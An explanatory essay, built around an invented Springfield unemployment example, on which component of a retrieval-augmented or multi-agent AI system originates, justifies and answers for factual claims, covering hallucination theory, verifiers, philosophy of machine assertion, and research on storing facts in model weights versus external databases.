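# Which component of an AI system should be responsible for factual claims

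## How an AI system comes to state a fact

A question-answering AI system takes a question and returns an answer, both in ordinary language. Some systems consist of a single language model, but many now combine several components, each with its own input and output: a model that writes, a search tool, a database, and a program that checks the result. The user receives the answer as one piece of prose, with little sign of which component supplied which fact. When a fact is wrong, people need to know where the error came in to fix it and to judge fairly which component should have caught it.

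Suppose a user asks how the job market did in 2025 in Springfield, an invented city, and the system replies, "Springfield's unemployment rate was 4.1% in 2025, the lowest in the state, because a battery plant opened." This reply makes three factual claims, where a factual claim is the smallest part of an answer that can be true or false by itself. The rate is a recorded value, listed in some statistics office's table. The ranking may not be in any table, since it comes from comparing Springfield's rate with the rate for every other city in the state. A newspaper may have asserted the cause and an economist may have argued for it, but it is not in any table because nobody measured it the way a survey measures unemployment.

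### Writing one token at a time

The generator, a language model, writes the system's words. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts well which token, a word or piece of a word, comes next. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every token it could write, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats on the longer text. No step in this process looks up a fact. After "Springfield's unemployment rate was", the token "4" may be likely because the training text contained the figure or because unemployment rates often start with a 4, and a reader can't tell which from the finished sentence.

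Researchers call the plausible falsehoods that result hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation starts from an easier task than writing, namely telling valid statements from errors. Take a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors, and sort it by the model's own probabilities, counting a statement as valid when its probability lies above a set threshold. If $\text{err}$ is the rate at which the model produces errors and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test set that this sorting gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

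$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ count the valid and the erroneous statements. The term $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often the training text does, and it is usually small after the first stage of training. The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is also small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model can't use a pattern to work out a birthday it has hardly seen, so it sorts valid statements from erroneous ones poorly and its error rate must be high. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has completed only the first stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. One year's unemployment rate in a mid-sized city seems to be the same kind of fact.

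Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains. Guessing is still largely avoidable. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, the lowest hallucination rate in autumn 2026 was 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so when that model lacked the right answer, it nearly always declined or answered only in part. Recall remains incomplete, since even the most accurate model on the test, a different one, answered only 68% of the questions correctly.

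### Looking it up

Retrieval-augmented generation puts relevant text in front of the generator before it writes. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built it from two components and a knowledge store, a collection of records outside the model. Their store was Wikipedia, cut into 21 million chunks of about 100 words. The retriever turns the question and every chunk into lists of numbers and picks the handful of chunks that match the question best, five or ten during training. The generator then takes the question and a retrieved chunk together as its input. In one version of the system the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

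$$p(y\mid x)\;\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_\eta(z\mid x)\;p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

where $z$ runs over the $k$ best chunks, $p_\eta$ is the weight the retriever gives a chunk, and $p_\theta$ is the generator's probability of writing $y$ with that chunk in its input. An answer scores well if the well-matched chunks make it likely.

The second factor still depends on the generator's weights, so the system can state a correct fact even when its search finds nothing useful. On one set of test questions, it gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved chunk contained it. Knowing that a system has a retriever therefore isn't enough to tell where a claim came from.

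In other systems the generator itself makes the request, through a tool call. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, where the model generates the call and its inputs. In the paper's example, a user wants to know today's weather. The model writes "It is" and then the tokens of a call to a weather service. The software pauses the model, runs the call and replaces it with the result, "sunny", and the model continues from there. For Springfield, the call might be a database query that returns "4.1" from the table. The model would still choose the table, the city and the year, and write the words around the number.

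Knowledge stores include graphs, tables and document collections. A knowledge graph holds facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Springfield, is a city in, the state) or (battery plant, opened in, Springfield). Because the object of one triple can be the subject of another, a query can follow links from the state to its cities and from each city to its employers. An unemployment rate is harder to fit into a triple because it belongs to both a place and a year. A designer can solve this by giving the measurement its own entry, with separate triples for the place, year and value. Programs query tables and graphs in formal languages, commonly SQL for tables and SPARQL for graphs, and get back exactly the records that meet the stated conditions. A search over documents returns passages that resemble the question, which a person or program must then read to find the answer.

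### When one text backs another

A passage can closely resemble a claim and still contradict it, so a verifier, the component that judges whether given evidence supports a claim, has to test for entailment, which is stricter than resemblance. One text entails another when a reader who accepts the first would have to accept the second. Lewis and colleagues also tried their system on FEVER, a task with three possible verdicts: Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it, or does not contain enough information to decide. "Unemployment in Springfield averaged 4.1% in 2025" supports the rate in the example, "It averaged 4.6%" refutes it, and "Unemployment in Springfield fell in 2025" is on the right topic but does not contain enough information to decide.

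A text can entail a claim even if the text is wrong. If the statistics office later revises Springfield's rate to 4.4%, last spring's press release still entails 4.1%. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a model to back each answer with a quotation, tested it on questions that target common misconceptions, and concluded that "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

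### From one search to teams of agents

The 2020 system searched once, before writing. A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to issue browser commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote. The model composed its answer from the passages it had quoted, so that human raters could judge accuracy without doing the research themselves. GopherCite (Menick and colleagues, 2022) constrained the model's output so that every quotation matched its source word for word. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) had a model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the resulting text. The model could then place calls without a person marking where they belonged. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) describes a class of systems in which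 the language model chooses at each step whether to search, reason, use another tool or stop. Many of these systems are now teams of agents. The blogger Simon Willison quotes a definition of an agent from the AI company Anthropic, a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a system with a lead agent that plans, sub-agents that search in parallel and another sub-agent that handles citations. It uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The Google agent announced in *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) searches the open web, a customer's own files and specialist sources such as financial data providers.

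### One question through the whole system

AI systems differ in how they are designed. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) describes one system in enough detail to follow the Springfield question through it. That system has no verifier, but the example can use the one from *PANINI-DR* (2026), a research system that checks each finding before recording it.

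The orchestrator, the model that directs the other agents, receives the user's question and passes on a list of tasks, each with a search query and a note on what to look for. Here, one task might cover Springfield's 2025 rate, another the rates of the other cities, and a third the reasons for the change. The retriever takes each query and passes on matching documents or records from the knowledge store. Reader agents, which are also language models, read these in batches and extract short pieces of evidence, each with an identifier that links it to its source. An aggregator merges the pieces for each task into a mini-report, removing duplicates and keeping the identifiers attached. It is also meant to reconcile conflicting evidence or flag the conflict.

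The verifier receives a proposed answer to one subquestion together with the evidence cited for it. In *PANINI-DR*, fixed rules first confirm that the answer is of the expected type (a percentage, for the rate) and has the required evidence attached. A language model then judges whether the evidence supports the answer and whether it distinguishes that answer from plausible alternatives. The second judgment helps when, for example, several towns are named Springfield and the percentage may come from a table for the wrong one. If both judgments are positive, the system records the finding with its evidence. Otherwise, the verifier sends back a note on what is missing or ambiguous, and the agent that proposed the answer can try again a limited number of times. Some verifiers can also write the claim themselves. The one in *VeriTrace* (2026) is instructed to output a corrected answer when the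 evidence fails to support the original.

When the orchestrator finds the material sufficient, or the computing budget runs out, it calls the writer. The writer is the generator in the strict sense, the model whose words the user reads. It turns the mini-reports into the finished answer, with a list of references. Two other language models have already handled the evidence for the rate, and any of the three could have dropped the year or swapped the city. The verifier approved the findings separately, before the writer joined them into one sentence. Other designs review at the end. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) describes a review agent that receives all the findings once research stops and must attribute every claim to its source. The system in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Liu, 2026) reviews the assembled report as a whole and then revises particular passages.

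### What the rate, the ranking and the cause each need

Few sources are better than a database for the rate. One record holds the value, so the generator only has to copy it, and a verifier can compare the two numbers. Someone must first decide whether "Springfield" means the city or the metropolitan area, and whether "in 2025" means the yearly average or the December figure. After that, the database can both supply and justify the claim.

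Ranking Springfield's rate as the lowest in the state requires every city's rate, for the same year and by the same measure. A query that sorts all the records will find the lowest. A retriever that returns ten passages cannot establish which of sixty cities has the lowest rate, however good the passages are, but a generator may still write "the lowest" after reading about ten cities. Given only a passage on Springfield's own rate, a verifier should return "not enough information". A newspaper line calling the rate the lowest in the state would entail the claim, but the claim would then rest on the newspaper's comparison, which the system did not receive. A single missing record can also make the ranking wrong without affecting Springfield's own figure.

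The database's record of events isn't enough to establish the cause. It may show that the plant opened in March, that it hired 900 people and that unemployment then fell, but all of this could be true even if the plant made little difference. Other employers may have been hiring. Jobless residents may have moved away or given up looking for work, which also lowers the rate because the usual definition of unemployment counts only people who are looking for work. To show that the plant brought the rate down, someone has to estimate what the rate would have been without it, and a lookup can return that estimate only if an analyst has already published it.

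A retriever can find such a study, or a speech in which the mayor credits the plant, and a verifier can confirm that the speech does so. The speech supports only the weaker claim that the mayor credits the plant, which a document can settle. The generator easily produces "because", since the word often appears between good economic news and a new factory. The plant's opening is on record, so a verifier that treats the whole clause as one claim may find a news story about the opening and mark the clause as supported without checking the "because".

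## What it means for a component to be responsible for a claim

Suppose a user complains that the answer was wrong to attribute Springfield's low unemployment to the battery plant, which had little to do with it. An engineer wants to know which component introduced the causal claim. An editor wants to know what evidence supported it. The user wants somebody to correct it and, if she lost money by acting on it, to compensate her. All three could ask who or what was responsible for the claim, and the right answer may be different for each.

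The origin of a claim is the component that fixed its content. When a database returns "4.1" and the generator copies the number into a sentence, the database is the origin of the number, even though the generator wrote the sentence. One test is to imagine changing one component and leaving the others alone. If a different value in the database would have changed the number in the answer, the database fixed the number. The warrant is the record or check that would justify the claim, here the row for Springfield in the statistics office's table. An invented figure has an origin but no warrant. Answerability is the duty to explain a false claim, correct it and remedy its effects, and only people and organisations can bear it.

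### Four hard cases

Suppose the statistics office revised Springfield's rate from 4.1% to 4.4% in March, and the system's copy of the table dates from February. The database returns 4.1, the generator copies it, and a verifier confirms that the output matches the record. The claim originates in the database, whose record justified it in February but no longer does, though the record would still justify the weaker claim that the office first reported a rate of 4.1%. Every component did what its designers intended, so the fault lies in the schedule for refreshing the table, which somebody at the company running the system chose. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for standards on what AI systems may state, would excuse a falsehood that came from a misleading source if there were good reasons to believe that source. An operator who knew that the office revises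 its figures every March would have had no good reason to believe the February table in April.

In another system, the generator writes 4.1% from its weights, and a separate step finds the office's table and attaches a link to it. The claim is true and the table supports it, so it has a good warrant. Its origin is still the generator, which would have written 4.1% whatever the table contained. If the office revises the figure in the table, the generator will keep writing 4.1% until somebody retrains the model or the citation step starts to reject the mismatch.

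When a verifier passes the false "because", the generator is still the origin of the claim, since the verifier only approved existing words. (A verifier that rewrites claims becomes the origin of whatever it writes.) The approval is not a warrant for the "because", though it looks like one, because the verifier compared the sentence with a news story about the plant's opening, and the user never disputed that the plant opened. Engineers need to repair both the generator and the verifier, but neither repair settles what the company owes the user. If the company advertised its answers as fact-checked, having a verifier probably increases its duty to her, because she had more reason to believe the answer.

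A system can also draw a false conclusion from correct figures. Suppose 50,000 people in Springfield were working or looking for work in 2024 and 4.6% of them were unemployed, so 47,700 had jobs. In 2025 the total fell to 49,000 and the rate to 4.1%, so 46,991 had jobs. A system looks up both rates correctly and writes, "Unemployment fell from 4.6% to 4.1%, so more people in Springfield have jobs," when about 700 fewer do. The database is the origin of the two rates, but the generator is the origin of the conclusion. The records for the rates do not warrant that conclusion, which requires a count of people with jobs. A citation at the end of the sentence, or a log that lists one origin per sentence, hides that the rates and the conclusion have different origins.

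### Whether a machine can assert

In all four cases, a company owed the duty to the user. Philosophers have reached a similar conclusion by asking whether a machine can assert something, which means stating it as true and so becoming responsible for defending it.

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, divides the author's role into supplying a message's content and giving it force. Force is what the speaker does by saying something, such as informing, promising or warning. A machine can supply the content, such as driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that no engineer wrote and perhaps no one had considered before. Nickel traces the force to a person or company, or to nobody. He compares the machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She picks the brand and does the talking, but questions about why she bought whole wheat flour go to him. Nickel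 calls this proxy speech. It can fail, as when a company whose system sells airline tickets at outdated prices argues that the sales do not bind it because they did not reflect its intentions. Nickel therefore expects law and convention to partly settle who is responsible.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, deny that today's language models can assert. They argue that an entity can assert only if it produces outputs whose function is to describe and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A model that has completed only the first stage of training fails the descriptive requirement. Models further trained for correctness may meet it, but they cannot be sanctioned. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain why. People can keep track of a chatbot's credibility, and training on human ratings may make it sensitive to their judgements, but a sanction also requires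 that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. It seems implausible that the button sanctions the thermometer. It also seems implausible that engineers sanction a verifier with a poor record by replacing it, since the verifier loses nothing.

The idea of proxy speech has problems too. Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two kinds of proxy. One reads out a script and asserts nothing herself. The other is free to interpret, and she asserts something about what her employer believes, which requires a speaker's abilities. A generator has much of the second proxy's freedom but, on their view, lacks the standing of a speaker. Williams and Bayne add that a general-purpose chatbot often has no clear principal, the party it speaks for. A police department that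 lets a system issue traffic fines has in effect endorsed the fines in advance, but it is hard to name anyone who endorsed a chatbot's figure for Springfield. Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters" because they have, in part, some of the abilities behind assertion, like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that the commitments people make in speech run from one speaker to another, so ascribing them to a chatbot's owner leaves a gap.

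These objections are stronger against the idea that the company itself made the statement than against holding the company answerable for it. A bakery has to answer for a bad loaf even though it asserted nothing, and a company that offers answers to the public can have a duty to correct wrong ones for similar reasons.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that, since nobody can hold a machine to account for its output, the output justifies a belief only when one or more people accept responsibility for it. If someone disputes the claim, "the machine said so" may excuse the person who vouched for it, but it does not justify the claim. That person need not understand how the machine works, and long observation of its reliability may be enough. Sparrow and Flenady also warn against holding people responsible for outputs that they never vouched for or could not check. On this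 view, a published table has an advantage over a figure that a model generates from its weights, because the statistics office has accepted responsibility for the table's numbers, while the model's developer has probably never seen the figure.

Evans and colleagues propose standards that largely avoid the question of what a machine believes or intends. For every statement $S$ that a system makes, they define

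$$\text{honest:}\;\; \text{states}(S)\Rightarrow\text{believes}(S)\qquad\quad \text{truthful:}\;\; \text{states}(S)\Rightarrow\text{true}(S)$$

Honesty is hard to enforce in a system of many parts. Evans and colleagues compare such a system to a company whose spokesperson believes what she tells the public while other staff know it to be false. One might say the company has lied, even though she was honest. Testing for truthfulness only requires comparing the statement with the world. Because no system is right every time, the working standard is to avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. This standard takes into account the information the system had. Suppose a retriever in the Springfield system had found the March revision, an aggregator dropped it, and the generator wrote 4.1%.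 The system as a whole could have avoided the falsehood, so the company that built it could be accountable even though the generator never received the revision.

### The argument for resting claims on records

The case for moving factual claims out of a model's weights starts from what happens after a mistake:

1. A factual claim should rest where people can find a single error and correct it without disturbing other claims.
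2. Records in a knowledge store allow this.
3. A language model's weights largely do not.
4. Therefore factual claims should rest on records.

Correction matters so much because software repeats its errors. A clerk who misremembers Springfield's rate misleads a few callers, while a system with the wrong rate can give it to everyone who asks until somebody fixes it. Accuracy matters too, and a designer could reasonably prefer weights with one error in a thousand facts to a neglected database with one in twenty. The argument also assumes that somebody will receive reports of errors and act on them.

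Records are easy to correct because each value is stored in its own cell. Changing the cell for Springfield in 2025 changes every later lookup of that cell without affecting the other cities. A model's weights have no separate cell for each fact. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes the facts in an ordinary model as distributed across billions of parameters, and reports that attempts to remove chosen facts by further training often erase related ones. The paper's own model looks up specific facts in a database, so the researchers could remove facts by deleting entries.

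For a claim to rest on a record, the record must both justify the claim and be its source. Otherwise, corrections to the record will not reach the answer. If a generator produces a figure and the system adds a citation afterwards, the cited table may justify the figure, but correcting the table will not change the generator's figure.

### Objections and replies

Researchers can already inspect weights to some degree. Williams and Bayne describe an experiment on two LLaMA models in which Marks and Tegmark (2024) found directions in the models' internal activity that tracked whether an input statement was true. Shifting the activity along those directions made the models treat false statements as true and vice versa. A tool like this might reveal that a model treats "Springfield's rate was 4.1%" as true. It would not reveal where the figure came from, and it looks far too imprecise to change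 one city's rate. Methods that change particular facts come closer to what the argument requires, but Zhao and colleagues report that existing methods for removing facts work less well as the number of facts to be removed grows. The premise about weights describes current techniques, so better editing methods could make it false.

Records can also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues list noise in the database among the causes of error in their system, but say such errors are easy to trace. That helps only if somebody traces them, and an error in a database that no one audits can last as long as one in the weights. Easy editing is also a risk, since one careless or malicious change affects every answer that uses the record. A store that holds claims therefore needs a history of who changed what and limits on who may change it.

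The strongest objection to the conclusion is that many claims cannot be stored as records. The database that Zhao and colleagues built holds only simple facts about entities, and they regard going beyond these as an open problem. Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, offers a broader account of what could support a claim. In high-stakes domains, such as those that affect health, liberty or public debate, Jülich would let a system assert or deny a claim only if it can present a certificate that the public can inspect and contest, such as a set of cited records with a computation that others can audit. For Springfield's ranking, the certificate could contain every city's rate and the query that sorted them. For the claim about the battery plant, it would have to include a defensible estimate of the plant's effect. Without that estimate, the system would have to return "Undetermined".

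An AI system should take a value from a record whenever a record can hold it, and should show the derivation of any claim based on several records. A claim with neither a record nor a derivation can still appear as an opinion attributed to a named person.

Even a claim that matches a record exactly depends on a query, and choosing the query is a factual judgement. When a user asks how the job market in Springfield did, the generator may decide that the unemployment rate answers the question and that "Springfield" means the city. If it then queries the table for the metropolitan area by mistake, it will use a correct record to make a false claim about the city. Checking the choice with a second lookup would require another query. The problem is manageable because the system can print the query beside the answer, as in "city of Springfield, annual average, 2025", and a user can notice a mistake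 in it without knowing the right number.

A model's weights also store this kind of judgement fairly well. Zhao and colleagues distinguish common knowledge, such as the fact that Napoleon had a mother, from specific knowledge, such as her name. Common knowledge applies across contexts, so a model has many chances to learn it. Knowing how to interpret a question about unemployment seems to be common knowledge in this sense, though a mistake in it could make the answer wrong for every city.

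### What makes a good bearer of a claim

The bearer of a claim is the component on which the claim rests. A good bearer is inspectable, which means that a person who doubts a single claim can see what supports it. A log that only the company's engineers can open is inspectable for them but not for the user. A probability from the model does not meet this standard. Jülich accepts such numbers as part of a certificate but denies that they are enough on their own to entitle a system to assert anything. A good bearer is also correctable, which means that one change can correct the claim wherever it appears, soon after somebody reports the error.

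The responsible component should cover a wide range of questions and be able to report that it does not know, but these requirements are in tension. Evans and colleagues point out that a system that states nothing perfectly satisfies their definition of truthfulness, so a standard has to reward useful answers too. Jülich proves a limit on the opposite extreme, a system that returns "asserted" or "denied" for every claim in its declared scope, always with a sound certificate. Running such a system would settle every claim in that scope. But if even one claim has no certificate either way, the system must leave it undecided or answer it without a certificate. Jülich concludes that "Undetermined" is compulsory in such cases, so a designer may not tune the system to avoid it and reduce refusals. Each abstention also has to carry a coded reason, which could let a user tell a missing record from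 a conflict between two records.

Components differ in how they handle missing information. A database query that matches nothing returns an empty result. A similarity search returns the nearest passages even if none contains the answer, unless a designer sets a minimum score. A generator's weights cover more topics than most databases, but the generator has to learn to abstain when it lacks the answer.

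A component that checks claims should also be independent of the component that generates them. Suppose a generator gets 10% of its claims wrong and a verifier generally misses 10% of false claims. If the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the generator's, 1% of all claims are both false and approved. If the verifier is a copy of the same model and misses 60% of that model's errors, the share rises to 6%.

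Components that share evidence can fail to be independent even when they have nothing else in common. A verifier with a different design would still approve the outdated 4.1% if it read the same February table. A database can also share a generator's weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues filled theirs with facts that a language model had extracted from Wikipedia, and a check against such a database may repeat the extraction errors. For Springfield's rate, the statistics office's current table would be a better check.

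## Storing facts in model weights or in an outside database

Facts kept in records are easy to correct, and they don't take up a model's limited storage. A model has a fixed number of weights, and each can hold only so much information. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) prove one theorem about models that memorise facts and another about models that look them up, then train both kinds to test whether the theorems hold in practice.

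### How many facts the weights can hold

Here, a fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as (Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany). A dataset gives one value for every pairing of a name from a set $\mathcal N$ with an attribute from a set $\mathcal A$, so it holds $|\mathcal N|\times|\mathcal A|$ facts. A class of models is the set of all possible settings of the weights in one architecture. The class can learn a family of datasets if, for each dataset in the family, at least one setting recalls every value correctly. This definition does not require that training would reach that setting.

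The proof is a counting argument. One setting of the weights gives one fixed answer to each question, so it can recall only one dataset perfectly, and the class needs at least as many settings as there are datasets. With $P$ weights of $b$ bits each, there are at most $2^{bP}$ settings. If attribute $a$ can take $|V_a|$ values, there are $\prod_a |V_a|$ ways to fill in one person's entry, and that number raised to the power $|\mathcal N|$ for everyone's. Taking logarithms gives

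$$P \;\ge\; \frac{|\mathcal N|}{b}\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\log_2|V_a|$$

so the number of weights has to grow in proportion to the number of facts.

The invented biographies in Houliston and colleagues' experiments show the size of the bound. Each person has one of 7 possible birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. The base-2 logarithms of these numbers add up to about 31 bits per person, or 7.8 bits per fact. Earlier measurements cited in the paper suggest that language models store only about 2 bits per weight in practice. At that rate, a model needs about four weights for each fact.

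This lower bound is small for a large model. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) connects a language model to YAGO, a general knowledge graph with 109 million facts about 49 million entities. If the object of each fact could be any of those entities, each fact would take just under 26 bits, and at 2 bits per weight all of them would fit into about 1.4 billion weights. In practice the model would need more weights, since it must also recognise the names and do everything else that language models do, but the largest models probably have room for an encyclopedia. The theorem matters more for small models and for collections of facts that keep growing, such as every city's monthly statistics.

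### What a model with a lookup has to know

In the second theorem, the model can use a retrieval system that returns the correct value for any well-formed query and an error message for any other. A single transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with at most eight layers can then answer every question about every dataset in the family using the same weights, whereas the first theorem allows different weights for each dataset. The number of weights is at most proportional to $|\mathcal A|^2$, however many people are in the database.

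Houliston and colleagues prove this by designing the network. When asked "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?", the network recognises the fixed wording of a birthplace question, writes the start of a birthplace query and copies the name from the question token by token. When the database returns "Germany", the network copies the name and the value into a sentence. The same copying mechanism works for a thousand names or a billion. But the network needs a separate way to recognise each attribute, so its size depends on the number of attributes, $|\mathcal A|$.

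*T1* (2025), a paper on small models that check arithmetic, contains a similar theorem. To judge whether $a+b=c$ from stored examples, with $a$ and $b$ below $M$, a model must retain information that grows as $M^3$. If a tool does the addition, the model needs to retain none. A model could also avoid storing examples by learning the rule for addition, but there is no rule for deriving facts like a person's birthplace.

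The theorem about lookups assumes that the tool is correct. It would hold equally well for a database full of false birthplaces, which the model would recall perfectly. It also assumes that questions follow fixed templates and that each name identifies one person, so the model never has to resolve an ambiguous name. And it proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. When Schick and colleagues trained models of different sizes to place tool calls in ordinary text, those with 124 million and 355 million weights generally did about as well without the tools as with them. A clear benefit appeared at around 775 million weights. The exception was Wikipedia search, which also helped smaller models, they suspect because it was easier to use.

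### From memorising to querying

To test the theorems, Houliston and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, with between 2,000 and 600,000 weights, and looked for the smallest that could recall at least 95% of the facts. Models without a database needed roughly eight more weights for each added fact, about twice the theoretical minimum of four. For small datasets the requirement grew more slowly, which the theorem doesn't explain. Models with a database also needed more weights at first, but the requirement levelled off at around 1,000 facts.

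It rose at first because these models were memorising too. Houliston and colleagues tested them on new databases, whose facts had not appeared in training. Models trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts did worse there than a model that gives the same value for every question. Past that point, accuracy on new databases jumped and then stayed stable, because the models had learned how to write a query. So a model trained to use a database can still end up memorising its answers. It would score well on the training facts, and only testing it on a database with different facts would reveal the problem.

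Facts that depend on one another are an exception to the case against memorising. In a further experiment, a person's birthplace, address and occupation were each determined by family name with probability $\alpha$ and random otherwise, so at $\alpha = 1$ all members of a family shared them. As $\alpha$ rose, smaller models could reach 95% recall from their weights alone, because they could learn one pattern instead of many separate facts.

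Storing a pattern takes less space than storing each fact, but a model that has learned a family's pattern can give a plausible but wrong birthplace for the one cousin who was born abroad. Springfield's unemployment rate is presumably close to last year's rate and to the rates of neighbouring cities, so weights can hold a good estimate of it in little space, but a user who asks for the rate wants the published figure. Odonnat (2026), in a talk with the same title as the paper, concludes, "Better to learn to use tools than to memorize facts." That seems right for birth dates and published rates, but less clearly right for regularities, which take little space and which a model needs to understand a question at all.

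Memorising facts can also damage a finished model. Houliston and colleagues took six existing models, from 135 million to 8 billion weights, and trained them further on 500 to 50,000 invented facts until they recalled 95%. They then tested the models on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible of four endings to a passage. Memorising lowered the scores, most of all in small models, and the larger models' scores also fell beyond 10,000 facts. Learning to query a database left the scores almost unchanged. It took fewer than 20 training steps once the dataset was large enough to make querying worthwhile, although the training was slightly unstable and worked best when the researchers stopped it early. Once in use, however, a model that queries has to write a query and wait for the reply each time somebody asks for a fact.

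### Rare facts and the reward for guessing

If large models have room for an encyclopedia, their gaps must have another cause, and one possibility is that many facts rarely appear in the training text. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often each kind of statement really occurs, must state falsehoods at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. This holds even if the text contains no errors.

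The proof uses an old statistical method that estimates the chance that the next item will be new from the share of items seen exactly once in a sample. If 20% of birthdays appear once, as in the earlier example, about 20% of those in fresh text will be new to the model. A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for unseen birthdays. Nearly all of it goes to falsehoods, because far more of the possible birthdays are false than true and nothing in the model's training distinguishes them. The theorem covers only arbitrary facts like these, and it doesn't apply to a model that gives up calibration, for instance by declining to answer.

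Whether a model learns to decline depends on scoring, and most tests reward guessing. As a remedy, the 2025 paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, while a right answer still earns one point and abstaining earns none. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average score for giving it is then

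$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p>t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 60% sure should abstain.

Better scoring can teach a model to admit ignorance but cannot supply the missing fact. On the closed-book test from Artificial Analysis, where models answer without searching, even the most accurate model did not correctly answer about a third of the questions. A lookup can supply the missing fact if the database has it. It also avoids the problem behind the theorem, because a generator that copies a birthday from a record doesn't have to spread probability over all the birthdays it has never seen.

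### Training a model without the answers

Ordinary training teaches a model to predict every fact in its text, including facts that a database could supply. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) describes how to avoid this. The resulting model is called a limited memory language model, or LMLM.

To prepare the training text, GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, first marks up 1,000 documents by inserting a lookup before each specific fact. In "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", the lookup goes after "born on" and contains the entity (Napoleon), the relation (birth date) and the returned value (August 15, 1769). The original date stays in the text after the lookup. The researchers then use a second model, deliberately trained only lightly on these documents, to measure how surprising each lookup is, and they discard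 the most surprising tenth. These lookups tend to be badly formatted, too specific or unsupported by the surrounding text. A third model is trained on what remains and marks up the whole training corpus, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The 54.6 million triples in its lookups become the database.

Training then proceeds as usual, except for one change in the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce:

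$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \,\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives it based on the tokens before it. The switch $m_t$ is 0 for the tokens of a returned value and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for all other tokens. The model therefore isn't penalized for failing to predict the date inside the lookup, but it still learns to write the query. Because the date appears again in the sentence itself, the model also learns to copy it from the lookup.

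When someone uses the finished model, it writes until it completes a query. The software then pauses the model and finds the database entry whose wording is most similar to the query. It inserts that entry's value unless the similarity is below a set threshold. The model then continues the sentence. Matching by similarity tolerates small differences in wording, but it can return a value from the wrong entry.

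Zhao and colleagues compared each LMLM with a standard model of the same size, trained on the same text without lookups. One measure was FActScore, the share of small claims in a generated biography that a trusted source supports. At 382 million weights, the standard model scored 14.0 and the LMLM 31.9, close to the 34.0 of Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure entities, accuracy rose from 22.7% to 50.8%. The gain was smaller on T-REx, where the task is to complete a factual statement, with scores rising from 52.0% to 58.1%.

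Switching off the LMLM's database tests how much the model had memorised anyway. Its FActScore dropped to 12.8, little below the standard model's 14.0, so this measure barely distinguishes a model that has avoided memorising from one that had little to recall in the first place. On T-REx, which is more informative, the LMLM scored 38.5% without its database, against 52.0% for the standard model. This suggests that hiding the values reduced memorising but left a good deal of it, so an editor who corrects a record can't assume that the old value is gone from the weights.

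The deletion test was cleaner because it used fictional facts. They came from TOFU, a benchmark for removing knowledge from models, which has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Zhao and colleagues deleted the database entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never trained on the deleted facts, and the model answered other questions as well as before. Deleting all trace of real people would probably be harder because they appear in many sentences that an automatic annotator may fail to mark.

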